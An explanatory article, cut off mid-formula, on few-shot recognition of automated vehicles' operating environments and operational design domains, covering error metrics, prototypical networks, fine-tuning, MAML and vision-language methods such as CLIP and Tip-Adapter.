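# Few-shot recognition of operating environments and its reliability in safety-relevant perception

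## What is an operating environment, and why learn to recognise it from few examples?

Few-shot recognition of operating environments is a branch of machine perception in which an automated vehicle or robot learns, from a handful of labelled images, to recognise the kind of surroundings it is in, including the type of road, weather, light and terrain. Machines need this ability because manufacturers design and test them for particular conditions, and approval covers only those conditions. For example, a car approved for dry roads in daylight might drive into fog at dusk. No part of the car has failed, and its software still finds lane lines in the camera images, though fewer and later than before. But the tests behind the approval did not include fog or dusk, so the car has to detect that it has left the conditions they covered.

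A car can determine some operating conditions without sensing them. A clock and a calendar give the time of sunset, and a map gives the road type. But these sources don't show fog in one valley, mud on a farm track, or lane paint that has worn away since the last survey. To detect such conditions, the car needs a recogniser, a component that takes in sensor data (here mostly camera images) and reports which conditions are present.

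### Operating environment and operational design domain

An operating environment is the surroundings and conditions in which a system is working. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions for which the makers of an automated system designed it. Most of the field uses the wording from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2021 edition, which defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

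The ODD is a specification, while the operating environment is what actually surrounds the vehicle. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a proposed machine-readable format for ODDs from an automotive standards association, lists confusing the two as a common misuse of terms. A vehicle exits its ODD when its surroundings no longer match the specification. For example, a parked car with a daylight-only feature exits that feature's ODD at nightfall.

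The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the conditions into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is fixed in place and includes lanes, junctions, road surfaces and signs, as well as things that change state, such as traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, particulates in the air, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. In the example above, the motorway is scenery, the fog and dusk are environmental conditions, and a lorry ahead is a dynamic element. The standard sets out how to write down an ODD, but its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the conditions, which is the task of a recogniser.

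The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) also applies to other machines. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* gives three examples: a driverless train may need an isolated and monitored route, a mobile robot's ODD may require that no people are in the work area, and aircraft automation may be used only for take-off and landing. For a ferry, the limits might be wave height and visibility, and for a forestry robot, the slope and softness of the ground.

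ODDs have also entered regulation. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, the draft requires manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other traffic. Deciding what counts as proof that a system respects those limits is harder, and depends on how much testing a safety claim needs.

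### What the output is for

The simplest use of a recogniser is to permit or refuse activation. In the Volkswagen-led paper *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) say the system should engage only inside its declared ODD. If it meets something outside the ODD, such as a road without markings, it should either block engagement or promptly begin a safe fallback, which may be a minimal risk manoeuvre such as a controlled stop in a safe place. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, adds the other option of handing control back to a human driver.

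A change of conditions in the middle of a drive is harder to handle than blocking activation in a parked car, because the vehicle is already committed to a speed and a distance that suited the old conditions. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* works through a case of one car following another on a highway. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. When rain starts, the maximum braking force drops and the required gap grows, so a car that was following at a safe distance is now too close. It can fall back, but that takes time. The paper therefore sets two thresholds, one based on whether the car could still avoid a collision if the one in front braked hard, and the other on how long it will take to regain a safe distance. These decide whether the car may carry on or must execute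 a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a recogniser reports the rain ten seconds late, part of the time available for falling back is gone before the calculation begins.

A third use is to adjust how the vehicle perceives its surroundings while automated driving continues. *ContextVLM* (Sural, Naren and Rajkumar, 2024) lists how conditions affect each sensor. Darkness degrades camera images but does not affect lidar (ranging by laser) or radar. Rain, snow, fog and dust also degrade camera images, but the vehicle can rely on radar in these conditions. Tunnels block satellite positioning, so the vehicle has to estimate its position from motion sensors and lane markings. A vehicle that recognises these situations can weight each sensor accordingly. For the car in the fog, the same report could therefore end automated driving if the car's ODD excludes fog, or only increase its reliance on radar if the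 ODD includes fog.

### Missed conditions and false alarms

A recogniser can miss a condition that is present or raise a false alarm about one that is absent. If it misses fog, for example, the system keeps driving in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe. A false alarm is mostly harmless in a parked car, since the driver just has to drive. On the road, it can trigger an unnecessary fallback or disengagement, which, as Ünal and colleagues point out, is itself hazardous in dense traffic.

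When the recogniser looks for a permitted condition instead of a forbidden one, a false alarm can have the effect of a miss. If it reports "dry road" on a wet road, the error is formally a false alarm, but it has the effect of a miss because the system stays on when it should not. When interpreting a published error rate, it helps to know which kind of condition the recogniser was looking for.

Two ratios describe these errors. Recall is the share of true occurrences that the recogniser reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are true. Suppose an engineer tests a fog recogniser on 1,000 images, 50 of which show fog:

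| | Recogniser reports fog | Recogniser reports no fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog present | 40 | 10 (missed conditions) | 50 |
| Fog absent | 20 (false alarms) | 930 | 950 |

Recall is 40/50, or 80%, and precision is 40/60, or about 67%. Accuracy, the share of all images that the recogniser gets right, is 970/1,000, or 97%. Accuracy is the least informative of the three here, because a recogniser that never reported fog would reach 95% accuracy with a recall of zero.

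Precision also depends on how common the condition is. The recogniser in the table raises a false alarm on 20 of 950 clear images, or 2.1%. On a route where only 50 of 10,000 images show fog, at the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would still find 40 of the 50 but would also raise about 209 false alarms on the 9,950 clear images. Its precision would fall to 16%, so about five in six of its fog reports would be wrong, even though it performed respectably on the test set. Most recognisers produce a score, and the engineer chooses the threshold above which that score counts as a report. A lower threshold catches more fog but raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on what the report triggers.

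### Why labelled examples are scarce

The usual way to build a recogniser is to train a network on thousands of labelled images of each condition. This is difficult for operating environments, partly because the conditions of most interest are uncommon. Two of the best-known driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, consist mainly of city driving in good weather by day. NuScenes has no images of snow, tunnels or off-road driving, and Sural and colleagues had to take 346 of their 1,467 hand-labelled images from the web to cover such cases. Collecting more of the same data does not help much. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch note that some conditions occur less often than others, so a detector may never become as accurate on them, although a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent mild one.

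Labelling alone takes a lot of work. Sural and colleagues answered 24 yes/no questions about every image, such as whether it was night, whether it was raining and whether there was a construction zone. For 1,467 images, they needed 35,208 answers by hand. Their second set had 66,647 images and would have needed about 1.6 million answers, too many to reasonably produce by hand. They instead used several pre-trained models to label the images, kept the answers for which every model's confidence was above 90%, and checked a sample.

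The list of conditions changes too. Ünal and colleagues want a recogniser to accept new concepts as safety requirements evolve, and they consider building a dedicated model for each one an extremely high effort. ASAM, citing a British specification, accepts that a catalogue of ODD attributes can never be exhaustive. A manufacturer may want to widen the ODD, or new kinds of road user may appear, such as electric scooters, which Abrecht and colleagues use as their example of a road user missing from many datasets. Under the ordinary method, engineers have to go back through the archived images for each addition. Adding one yes/no question to a set of 66,647 images requires 66,647 new answers, and labelling cannot help if none of the archived images show the condition.

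Twenty-four yes/no conditions give 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible combinations, and each further condition doubles the number. Many are implausible, such as a sandstorm in falling snow, and a recogniser that answers each question separately has only 24 things to learn. But conditions change each other's appearance. A model that has seen snow only as a bright surface at noon may not recognise it at night, when it appears as streaks in the headlights. Sural and colleagues conclude that collecting several images of every combination is not feasible, and that conventional supervised training is therefore not practical.

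### The vocabulary of few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means learning to recognise a class from a handful of labelled examples, usually starting from a model already trained on much more data. Suppose an engineer wants a model to distinguish fog, rain, snow, dust and clear air, and has one labelled image of each. This is a 5-way 1-shot task, where "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. The model learns the new classes from these five images, called the support set, and must then classify unlabelled images, called query images.

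The result of such a trial depends on which five images the engineer happened to have. Researchers therefore run many trials, called episodes, and report the average accuracy. In each episode they draw a fresh support set, adapt the model and test it on query images. How good the average is depends on the number of classes, since guessing alone scores 20% in a 5-way task and 50% in a 2-way one. Ordinary episodes also treat every image as having exactly one right answer, but an image of a motorway in fog at dusk has at least three. A good score is therefore only indirect evidence about a recogniser that must report every right answer.

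Most of the knowledge in a few-shot system is in the encoder, a pre-trained network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives two pictures of fog similar embeddings even when the roads differ, so a few labelled images may be enough to identify which embeddings correspond to fog. Zero-shot recognition uses no labelled examples and works from the name or description of the class. A model used in either way may still have been trained on a lot of data. ViLT, the smaller of the two models that Sural and colleagues tested on driving scenes, was pre-trained on more than 10 million image-text pairs, some of which may well have shown fog.

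Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that both come from the same source, but Abrecht and colleagues give several reasons why this may not hold on the road: sensors age, the world changes, and any finite sample leaves gaps. Shift can occur without an ODD exit, as when a car well inside its ODD encounters a kind of street lighting that is in none of its training images. If all five fog images in a small support set come from one grey morning, the model may have learned to recognise the conditions of that morning rather than fog in general.

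### How few is "few"?

Authors use "few-shot" for very different amounts of data. In the classical tasks it means one or five images per class. Sural and colleagues apply it to training with 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, and other work uses it for thousands of images in total. Part of the variation comes from how examples are counted. Ten images per class adds up to 2,320 images for the 232 concepts in ODD-TAX-232, the test set that Ünal and colleagues assembled. An image labelled with answers to 24 questions can count as one example or as 24. An accuracy of 90% "with few examples" in one paper may therefore rest on a hundred times as many labels as the same figure in another, so readers need to check the number of classes, the labels per class and what counted as an example before comparing the two.

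## How does a model learn a new condition from a few labelled images?

Five labelled images are too few to train an image recogniser from scratch. A network has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and countless settings of them would fit the five images perfectly but give different answers for a sixth. Few-shot methods therefore start with a pre-trained encoder and use the support set only for a small last step. Vision-language models can also use the name of a condition in that step, but the older methods work from images alone. The methods differ mainly in how much of the system the support set can change, from none of the encoder's weights in a prototypical network to all of them in full fine-tuning.

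### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed the simplest of these methods. It represents each class by a single point, the average of its examples, and assigns a query image to the class whose point is nearest. The encoder f first turns each support image xᵢ into an embedding f(xᵢ). For each class k, the method then averages the embeddings of that class's support images, Sₖ, to get the prototype cₖ:

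cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the images xᵢ in Sₖ

Here |Sₖ| is the number of images in the class. For a query image x, the method computes the squared distance from f(x) to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities with a function called a softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

The exponential makes a short distance count for much more than a long one, and dividing by the sum over all classes j makes the probabilities add up to 1.

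Suppose that an encoder gives each image only two numbers, so that every image is a point on a sheet of paper. Three fog images lie at (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3), which puts the fog prototype at (2, 3). The clear-weather prototype is (5, 1), and a query image lies at (3, 2). Its squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 from the fog prototype and 2² + 1² = 5 from the clear one. The probability of fog is therefore exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−5)), or about 0.95. Two small changes to this example produce errors:

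| Case | Fog prototype | Query | Squared distance to fog | Squared distance to clear | Probability of fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 2 | 5 | 0.95 |
| One odd fog image | (0, 5) | (3, 2) | 18 | 5 | 0.000002 |
| Dust storm as query | (2, 3) | (20, 2) | 325 | 226 | about 10⁻⁴³ |

In the second row, an odd image at (−3, 9) replaces the fog image at (3, 3). It might be a picture taken with a water droplet on the lens. Its label is correct, since it does show fog, but with only three examples it has a third of the weight in the average. The prototype moves to (0, 5), and the model now labels the same query "clear". Adding examples reduces this effect slowly. In a set of ten fog images that otherwise averages (2, 3), the same swap would still leave the query with a fog probability of only 0.47. In a set of twenty, the probability would be 0.83.

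The dust storm in the third row belongs to neither class and is far from both prototypes. However, the softmax compares only the classes in the support set, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so almost all of the probability goes to clear weather, whose prototype is slightly closer. If the car's ODD excludes dust, the model misses this condition and reports clear weather with near certainty. The distance of 226, compared with 2 for the first query, would have been a warning, but the softmax discards that information.

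A single prototype also represents a class well only if the images of that class form one cluster, and fog by day and fog by night may form two. If daytime fog gathers around (2, 3) and night-time fog around (8, −1), the average of equal numbers of each is (5, 1), which is the clear-weather prototype, although no fog image lies near it. Using several prototypes per class would avoid this, but Snell and colleagues point out that it requires a way to group the examples first. An engineer can do that by labelling day fog and night fog as separate classes, which leaves fewer examples for each.

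The encoder learns over many training episodes. In each one, the program draws some classes from a large labelled collection, computes their prototypes from a few images, and adjusts the encoder so that other images of those classes get a higher probability for the correct class. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that the model can learn a new one from few examples. Snell and colleagues tested their network on *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark of 100 classes of everyday photographs. On five classes that the encoder had not seen, accuracy was 49.4% with one example per class and 68.2% with five. They also found that accuracy improved when training episodes had more classes than the final task.

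Once the encoder is trained, adding a condition to the recogniser takes little computation. Each support image passes through the encoder once, and the outputs are averaged. There is no training step on the support set that could overfit to the quirks of a few examples, but the average can still be wrong, as it was with the droplet.

### The role of the embedding

In the fog example, the support set only determined the positions of the two prototypes. The model could recognise a new fog image because the encoder already placed the two conditions in different regions of the embedding space. If an encoder put both conditions in the same region, the prototypes would almost coincide, and more examples would only locate that region more precisely.

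Ordinary training choices can produce such an encoder. Developers often train on altered copies of each image, with shifted colours or added blur, so that the encoder learns to disregard those changes. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, use this idea to train without labels. They treat every unlabelled image as its own class and make its support images by cropping, rotating, blurring and recolouring it. They leave out mirror images because orientation can carry meaning in letters, music notation and medical scans. The same reasoning would count against blur and colour changes when training a weather recogniser. Fog softens edges and washes out colours, so an encoder that ignores both changes may recognise fog poorly even if it is excellent at recognising lorries.

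*Meta-Baseline* (2020) found that two changes to the encoder's training each improved accuracy more than a change of classifier did. The experiment started from an existing few-shot system and changed one part after another, measuring accuracy on five *mini*ImageNet classes with one example each. Replacing a trained classifier with nearest prototypes raised accuracy from 50.8% to 52.2%. Later, training the encoder without random colour changes raised it from 53.4% to 56.1%, and using a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, raised it from 53.6% to 59.2%.

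### A new classifier on a frozen encoder

Expanding the squared distance shows that a prototypical network draws a flat boundary between classes. The term ‖f(x)‖² is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. What remains is a score for each class:

score(k) = 2cₖ·f(x) − ‖cₖ‖²

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. For a point (x, y) in the example, the fog score is 4x + 6y − 13 and the clear score is 10x + 2y − 26. At the query (3, 2), the scores are 11 and 8, and the difference of 3 gives the same probability of 0.95. The two scores are equal along the line 6x − 4y = 13, and the dust storm at (20, 2) is very far out on the clear side.

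A linear classifier has the same form, wₖ·f(x) + bₖ, but training on the support set determines the weights wₖ and the offset bₖ. The encoder's own weights stay frozen. The method assumes that a flat boundary in the embedding separates the conditions, but that boundary need not lie midway between two averages. Training can give more weight to the embedding values that distinguish fog from clear weather and less to the rest, which a plain average cannot do.

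A linear classifier can overfit in few-shot learning because it has far more values to set than images to set them from. The embeddings that Snell and colleagues used on photographs had 1,600 numbers, so a linear classifier for five classes would have 8,005 values to set. In a 1-shot task, it would have only five images. Many boundaries would classify those five images perfectly, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that the classifier will work on new images. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports an example with a frozen encoder called CoCa. With one image per class, accuracy was 67.4%, and adding lightly altered copies of the image raised it to 72.1%. Heavier alterations removed nearly all of that gain. With ten or twenty images per class, accuracy was 92–93% whatever the alterations. The experimenters had tuned the training settings by hand for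 each number of shots, using further labelled images that an engineer with one picture of each condition would not have.

A cosine classifier compares only the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths:

score(k) = f(x)·wₖ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖wₖ‖)

Ignoring length helps when length reflects something irrelevant, such as overall brightness, and hurts when length is informative. If the two prototypes from the example serve as the weights, the query at (3, 2) scores 0.923 for fog and 0.925 for clear weather, so the cosine rule narrowly chooses clear weather, whereas the distance rule chose fog with 95% confidence. The dust storm scores 0.995 for clear weather, and the calculation no longer includes its great distance from the other images, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

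Training a linear or cosine classifier takes little computing, because the encoder processes each support image only once unless the engineer adds altered copies. The classifier's accuracy depends on the encoder. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings of an encoder trained on unlabelled images averaged 93.0% over twelve datasets. They scored 99.7% on Flowers and 81.1% on SUN, a collection of scenes and the lowest of the twelve. Scene recognition is the task most like recognising an operating environment, though these are not few-shot scores. In specialised fields, the embedding may separate the classes badly. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a linear classifier needed the least computing of the strategies tested and had the lowest AUC, 59.5%. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random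 negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

When a frozen embedding does not separate the conditions, the remaining option is to change the encoder. Fine-tuning continues its training on the support set. A loss L measures how badly the model does on the labelled images, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a change of the weights θ raises the loss fastest. Each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

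θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)

The step size α is the learning rate. The method assumes that a few images are enough to show which direction to adjust the weights in. If all the fog pictures share a reflection on the bonnet, the encoder may learn to detect that reflection instead of fog.

One safeguard is to unfreeze only part of the encoder. Fu, Cao and Wu (2022), in *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, unfroze it block by block, starting with the block next to the classifier. Training the classifier alone worked best with one image per class, while also training the last of the network's five blocks worked best with five images per class. Fu and colleagues warn that accuracy otherwise varies widely from one small support set to another. They also penalise changes that fine-tuning makes to the embeddings of images from the original training collection, to keep the new examples from overwriting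 what the encoder learned earlier.

Newer encoders seem to tolerate more fine-tuning without overfitting. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned every weight on at most ten images per class and did not find the overfitting they had expected. The weights changed very little, with the largest changes in the later blocks. They argue that such small changes let the model keep its general knowledge. Their results probably differ from those of Fu and colleagues partly because of the pre-training data. Fu and colleagues pre-trained on the base classes of small benchmarks, while the best encoders in the newer work had learned from 142 million images or 400 million image-text pairs.

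Full fine-tuning still depends heavily on its settings. In one task with a single satellite image per class, Luo and colleagues saw accuracy range from around 20% to more than 60% as they varied the learning rates and the length of training. The best learning rate for the encoder varied by a factor of 25 across ten tasks from the same dataset. Engineers normally choose these settings using a separate set of labelled images, but someone with only one fog image has none to set aside. Luo and colleagues instead fine-tune several copies of the model with different settings and average their outputs. On the satellite images, averaging gave 70.7% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the best single setting and 42.5% for the worst.

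Fine-tuning requires only modest computing resources. On one older graphics card, Luo and colleagues needed 13.3 hours for 600 tasks, or about 80 seconds each, and 12.1 gigabytes of memory. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, took 5.5 hours and 7.1 gigabytes. In a vehicle, retesting may take more work than training. If the encoder is also used for lane or obstacle detection, fine-tuning it for fog can change those outputs too. Training a new classifier on a frozen encoder avoids this.

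Fine-tuned models can also lose more performance than frozen encoders when labels are scarce. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for recognising infrastructure in satellite images, cut the training data to 30% of its original size. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 27% for fine-tuned models and by 5–18% for linear classifiers on frozen encoders. But the linear classifiers started from a low score, and a fine-tuned model still scored highest on the reduced data, so a smaller drop is not by itself a good reason to prefer a frozen encoder.

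### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Fine-tuning takes the starting weights as given. Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few fine-tuning steps work well. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, train the model on many small tasks, using two nested updates. The inner update takes training task i and adapts a temporary copy of the weights to its support set Sᵢ:

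θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

The outer update then tests each adapted copy on different images from the same task, Qᵢ, and changes the shared starting weights to reduce the total loss:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

The gradient in the outer update is with respect to the original θ, and β is a second step size. One training task might be to tell fog from clear air and another to tell gravel from mud. The outer update adjusts θ so that the model classifies fog well after one step on a few fog images, whether or not it did before that step. Once the engineer has the real support set, they run only the inner update, for one or a few steps.

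The nested structure makes training expensive. Since θ′ᵢ already contains a gradient, the outer update has to differentiate a gradient. By the chain rule, each task contributes

(I − α∇²L(θ; Sᵢ)) ∇L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. Standard software can compute the product without building that matrix, but it needs an extra backward pass through the network. A cheaper version drops the second-derivative term, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, report nearly identical accuracy with it.

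MAML also needs a large supply of labelled training tasks and relies on the new task resembling them. Chen and colleagues trained their version for 60,000 episodes before the 1-shot tests and 40,000 before the 5-shot tests. If all the training tasks come from daytime city streets, small adjustments can adapt the starting weights to similar streets, but a few steps may not be enough to adapt them to a forest track at night. Like ordinary fine-tuning, the inner update can also overfit because it is computed from only a handful of images.

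### How much the choice of method matters

In the two years after 2017, many papers reported gains from new meta-learning methods, but they used different encoders and training details. Chen and colleagues re-implemented several of these methods in the same setup and compared them with a baseline. The baseline pre-trains an encoder in the ordinary way, freezes it and trains a linear classifier on the support set. They call the last step fine-tuning, although the encoder does not change. Earlier papers had underrated the baseline, partly because they trained it without altered copies of the training images. Adding these copies raised its 5-shot accuracy on *mini*ImageNet from 54.5% to 62.5%, about level with MAML.

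Their second test asked more of the methods. The encoder learned from the everyday photographs of *mini*ImageNet and then had to distinguish species of birds from five examples each. The columns below use different encoders, so only comparisons within a column are fair:

| Method (5-way 5-shot accuracy) | Everyday photographs, new classes | Birds, after training on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
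| Frozen encoder, linear classifier | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Frozen encoder, cosine classifier | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Prototypical network | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 62.7% | 51.3% |

On the bird images, the plain baseline beat every meta-learning method in the study. Chen and colleagues attribute this to adaptation, since the baseline trains a new classifier on the new images while the meta-learning methods rely on what they learned from one collection. MAML's accuracy rose considerably when they let it take 100 steps on the support set. Recognising operating environments is more like the bird test than the other test, because engineers will often start from an encoder trained on general photographs.

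By 2026, the choice of encoder affected accuracy far more than the method used to adapt it. Luo and colleagues compared both on ten datasets, with 600 tasks from each. With full fine-tuning, average accuracy ranged from 68.9% to 85.3% depending on the encoder. With the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, a linear classifier scored 77.2%, full fine-tuning 81.0%, LoRA 81.2% and the best of the more elaborate methods 82.3%. Simple fine-tuning is therefore still hard to beat by much, but a frozen encoder with a linear classifier, the baseline that did so well in 2019, now trails it by about four points. Luo and colleagues sometimes describe full fine-tuning as consistently better than methods such as LoRA, but their own averages contradict this.

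In contrast, *TinyViT-Batten* (2025), a small medical study, found that training with prototypes and episodes gave about 4% higher accuracy than standard transfer learning at telling brain scans of children with Batten disease from those of healthy children. It used about 405 training images and two classes, so it shows that episodic training can still help in a narrow task, but it is weak evidence against results from ten datasets. Prototypes also remain useful with modern encoders. *ShellfishNet* (2026) compared five encoders using prototypes averaged from 1 to 20 images per class of shellfish. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, was best at every number of images, reaching 83.4% with 20. However, all five encoders had first gone through full supervised training, so that result depended on many more than 20 labels per class.

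Performance also depends on which images the encoder was pre-trained on. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tested prototypical networks and two related methods on eight collections of small images, from handwriting and music notation to medical scans and everyday photographs. Pre-training raised performance by 33.4 percentage points when the encoder learned from other classes in the same collection, and by 23.8 points when it learned from a different collection. Standard few-shot benchmarks use the same collection, so their scores may overstate the performance an engineer would get without a large labelled set of road-weather images. For everyday photographs, the images in the study most like road scenes, the gap between the two kinds of pre-training was only two to three points.

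In the same experiments, fine-tuning on the support set helped more when the encoder had been pre-trained on a different collection. It then added 3.8 points with one image per class and 10.2 points with ten. After pre-training on the same collection, fine-tuning subtracted 0.5 points with one image and added 3.2 with ten. If an encoder has already learned from many kinds of road weather, fine-tuning it on a single fog image therefore offers little gain and may make it slightly worse.

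## What do vision-language models add?

Vision-language models learn from images together with their captions, so they can use the name of a class, such as "fog", which prototypical networks do not use. An engineer with a single fog image can start from what the vision-language model already associates with the word and use the image only to correct those associations.

### Scoring an image against written descriptions

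Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and to lower its similarity to the other 32,767 captions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation*, write the image half of this contrastive loss as

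L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

Here vᵢ and tᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th image and its caption, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. N is the number of pairs in the batch, and τ is a number called the temperature. The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions.

To classify weather, the engineer writes a description of each condition, such as "a foggy road", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding tₖ. For a new image x with embedding f(x), CLIP computes

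p(k | x) = exp(cos(f(x), tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), tⱼ)/τ)

This is the cosine classifier of the previous section followed by a softmax, except that the class weights come from text instead of the support set. The description therefore works as a ready-made classifier, with no labelled image of fog. The temperature determines how strongly the softmax responds to small differences. CLIP learned its value in training, with 1/τ capped at 100. With invented similarities for one image, the effect looks like this:

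| Description | Cosine similarity | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a foggy road" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| "a clear road" | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| "a rainy road" | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.03 becomes a probability of 94%. If a different wording lowered the fog similarity to 0.23, the model would classify the same image as clear, with a probability of 58%. Wording does matter this much in practice. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on one dataset of everyday objects. Radford and colleagues reduced the dependence on any one phrase by averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts per class, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

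As with prototypes, the model assigns one condition from the list even when the correct one is missing. A foggy motorway at dusk therefore needs separate lists for weather, light and road type.

Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings needed to match the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, which uses only a text description of each class. The median across their datasets was 5.4 images, with a range from less than one to 184. A single labelled image per class beat the description on two datasets, one of which consisted of satellite photographs.

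A classifier trained on a few labelled images can be less accurate than one that uses only a text description of each class. *Tip-Adapter* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that on ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on 16 images per class reached 56.1% accuracy, while zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder reached 60.3%. The linear classifier discards the text and must learn each class from its images alone. In a test by Radford and colleagues, by contrast, volunteers naming breeds of cats and dogs improved from 54% to 76% after seeing one example of each breed. The four methods below keep the text as a starting point.

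### Learning the prompt

Zhou and colleagues let training choose the wording. Their method, CoOp (for Context Optimization), replaces the words around the class name with M vectors that need not correspond to real words:

prompt for class k = [v₁][v₂] … [v_M][name of class k]

The text encoder processes this prompt like an ordinary sentence. The program computes the loss on the labelled images and passes the gradient back through the text encoder to update the vectors, while both encoders stay frozen. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, training sets 8,192 values, about as many as the linear classifier for five classes in the previous section, but here all classes share them. Each prompt still contains its class name, so the text encoder still distinguishes fog from rain, and the examples only have to adjust the context around the name.

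With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite images. Zhou and colleagues also describe one or two images per class as enough to beat hand-written prompts, but this is true on average and not for every dataset. On ImageNet, CoOp needed eight to overtake zero-shot CLIP.

### Storing the labelled images

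Tip-Adapter trains nothing. It stores the embedding of every labelled image along with its label, and adds a vote from these images to the text score:

score(k) = cos(f(x), tₖ) + α Σ exp(−β(1 − cos(f(x), f(xᵢ)))), summed over the images xᵢ in Sₖ

An image identical to the query has a vote of 1, and the vote shrinks as similarity falls. β sets how fast it shrinks, and α (here a weight, not a learning rate) sets how much the votes count relative to the text. Zhang and colleagues use a larger α when the new images differ more from the pre-training data.

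Suppose a foggy image has text similarities of 0.24 for fog and 0.26 for clear weather, so the text alone gives the wrong answer. The store holds one fog image with a similarity of 0.90 to the query and one clear image with 0.70. With β = 5, their votes are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−1.5) = 0.22. If α is 0.1, fog scores 0.30 and clear weather 0.28, so adding the examples corrects the error. If α is 0.01, the scores are 0.246 and 0.262, and the error remains. An engineer with no spare labelled images has to guess a suitable value for α.

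Since the images stay separate, this method avoids two problems of prototypes. It can store fog by day and fog by night without averaging them into something that resembles neither, and an image with a droplet on the lens mainly affects queries that look like it. Adding a new condition requires only a description and some new images. But every stored image adds to the score of its class, so a condition with 16 images has an advantage over one with a single image, and a condition with none gets no score from the stored images.

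A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, uses the stored embeddings as starting values and trains them, while the labels and both encoders stay fixed. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, this took five minutes, compared with 14 hours and 40 minutes for CoOp. Zero-shot CLIP scores 60.33% in the same comparison:

| Images per class (ImageNet) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 57.15% | 57.81% | 59.99% | 61.56% | 62.95% |
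| Tip-Adapter-F | 61.32% | 61.69% | 62.52% | 64.00% | 65.51% |

With one image per class, Tip-Adapter-F gains only one point over the text alone. Most of its accuracy at that stage comes from pre-training.

### Fine-tuning on yes/no questions

Some vision-language models take an image and a question together and produce an answer. Sural and colleagues' 24 questions about each driving scene fit this form, and it suits operating environments because "Is it foggy?" and "Is it dark?" can both have the answer yes. If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes", and y is 1 when the labelled answer is yes and 0 when it is no, fine-tuning reduces the loss

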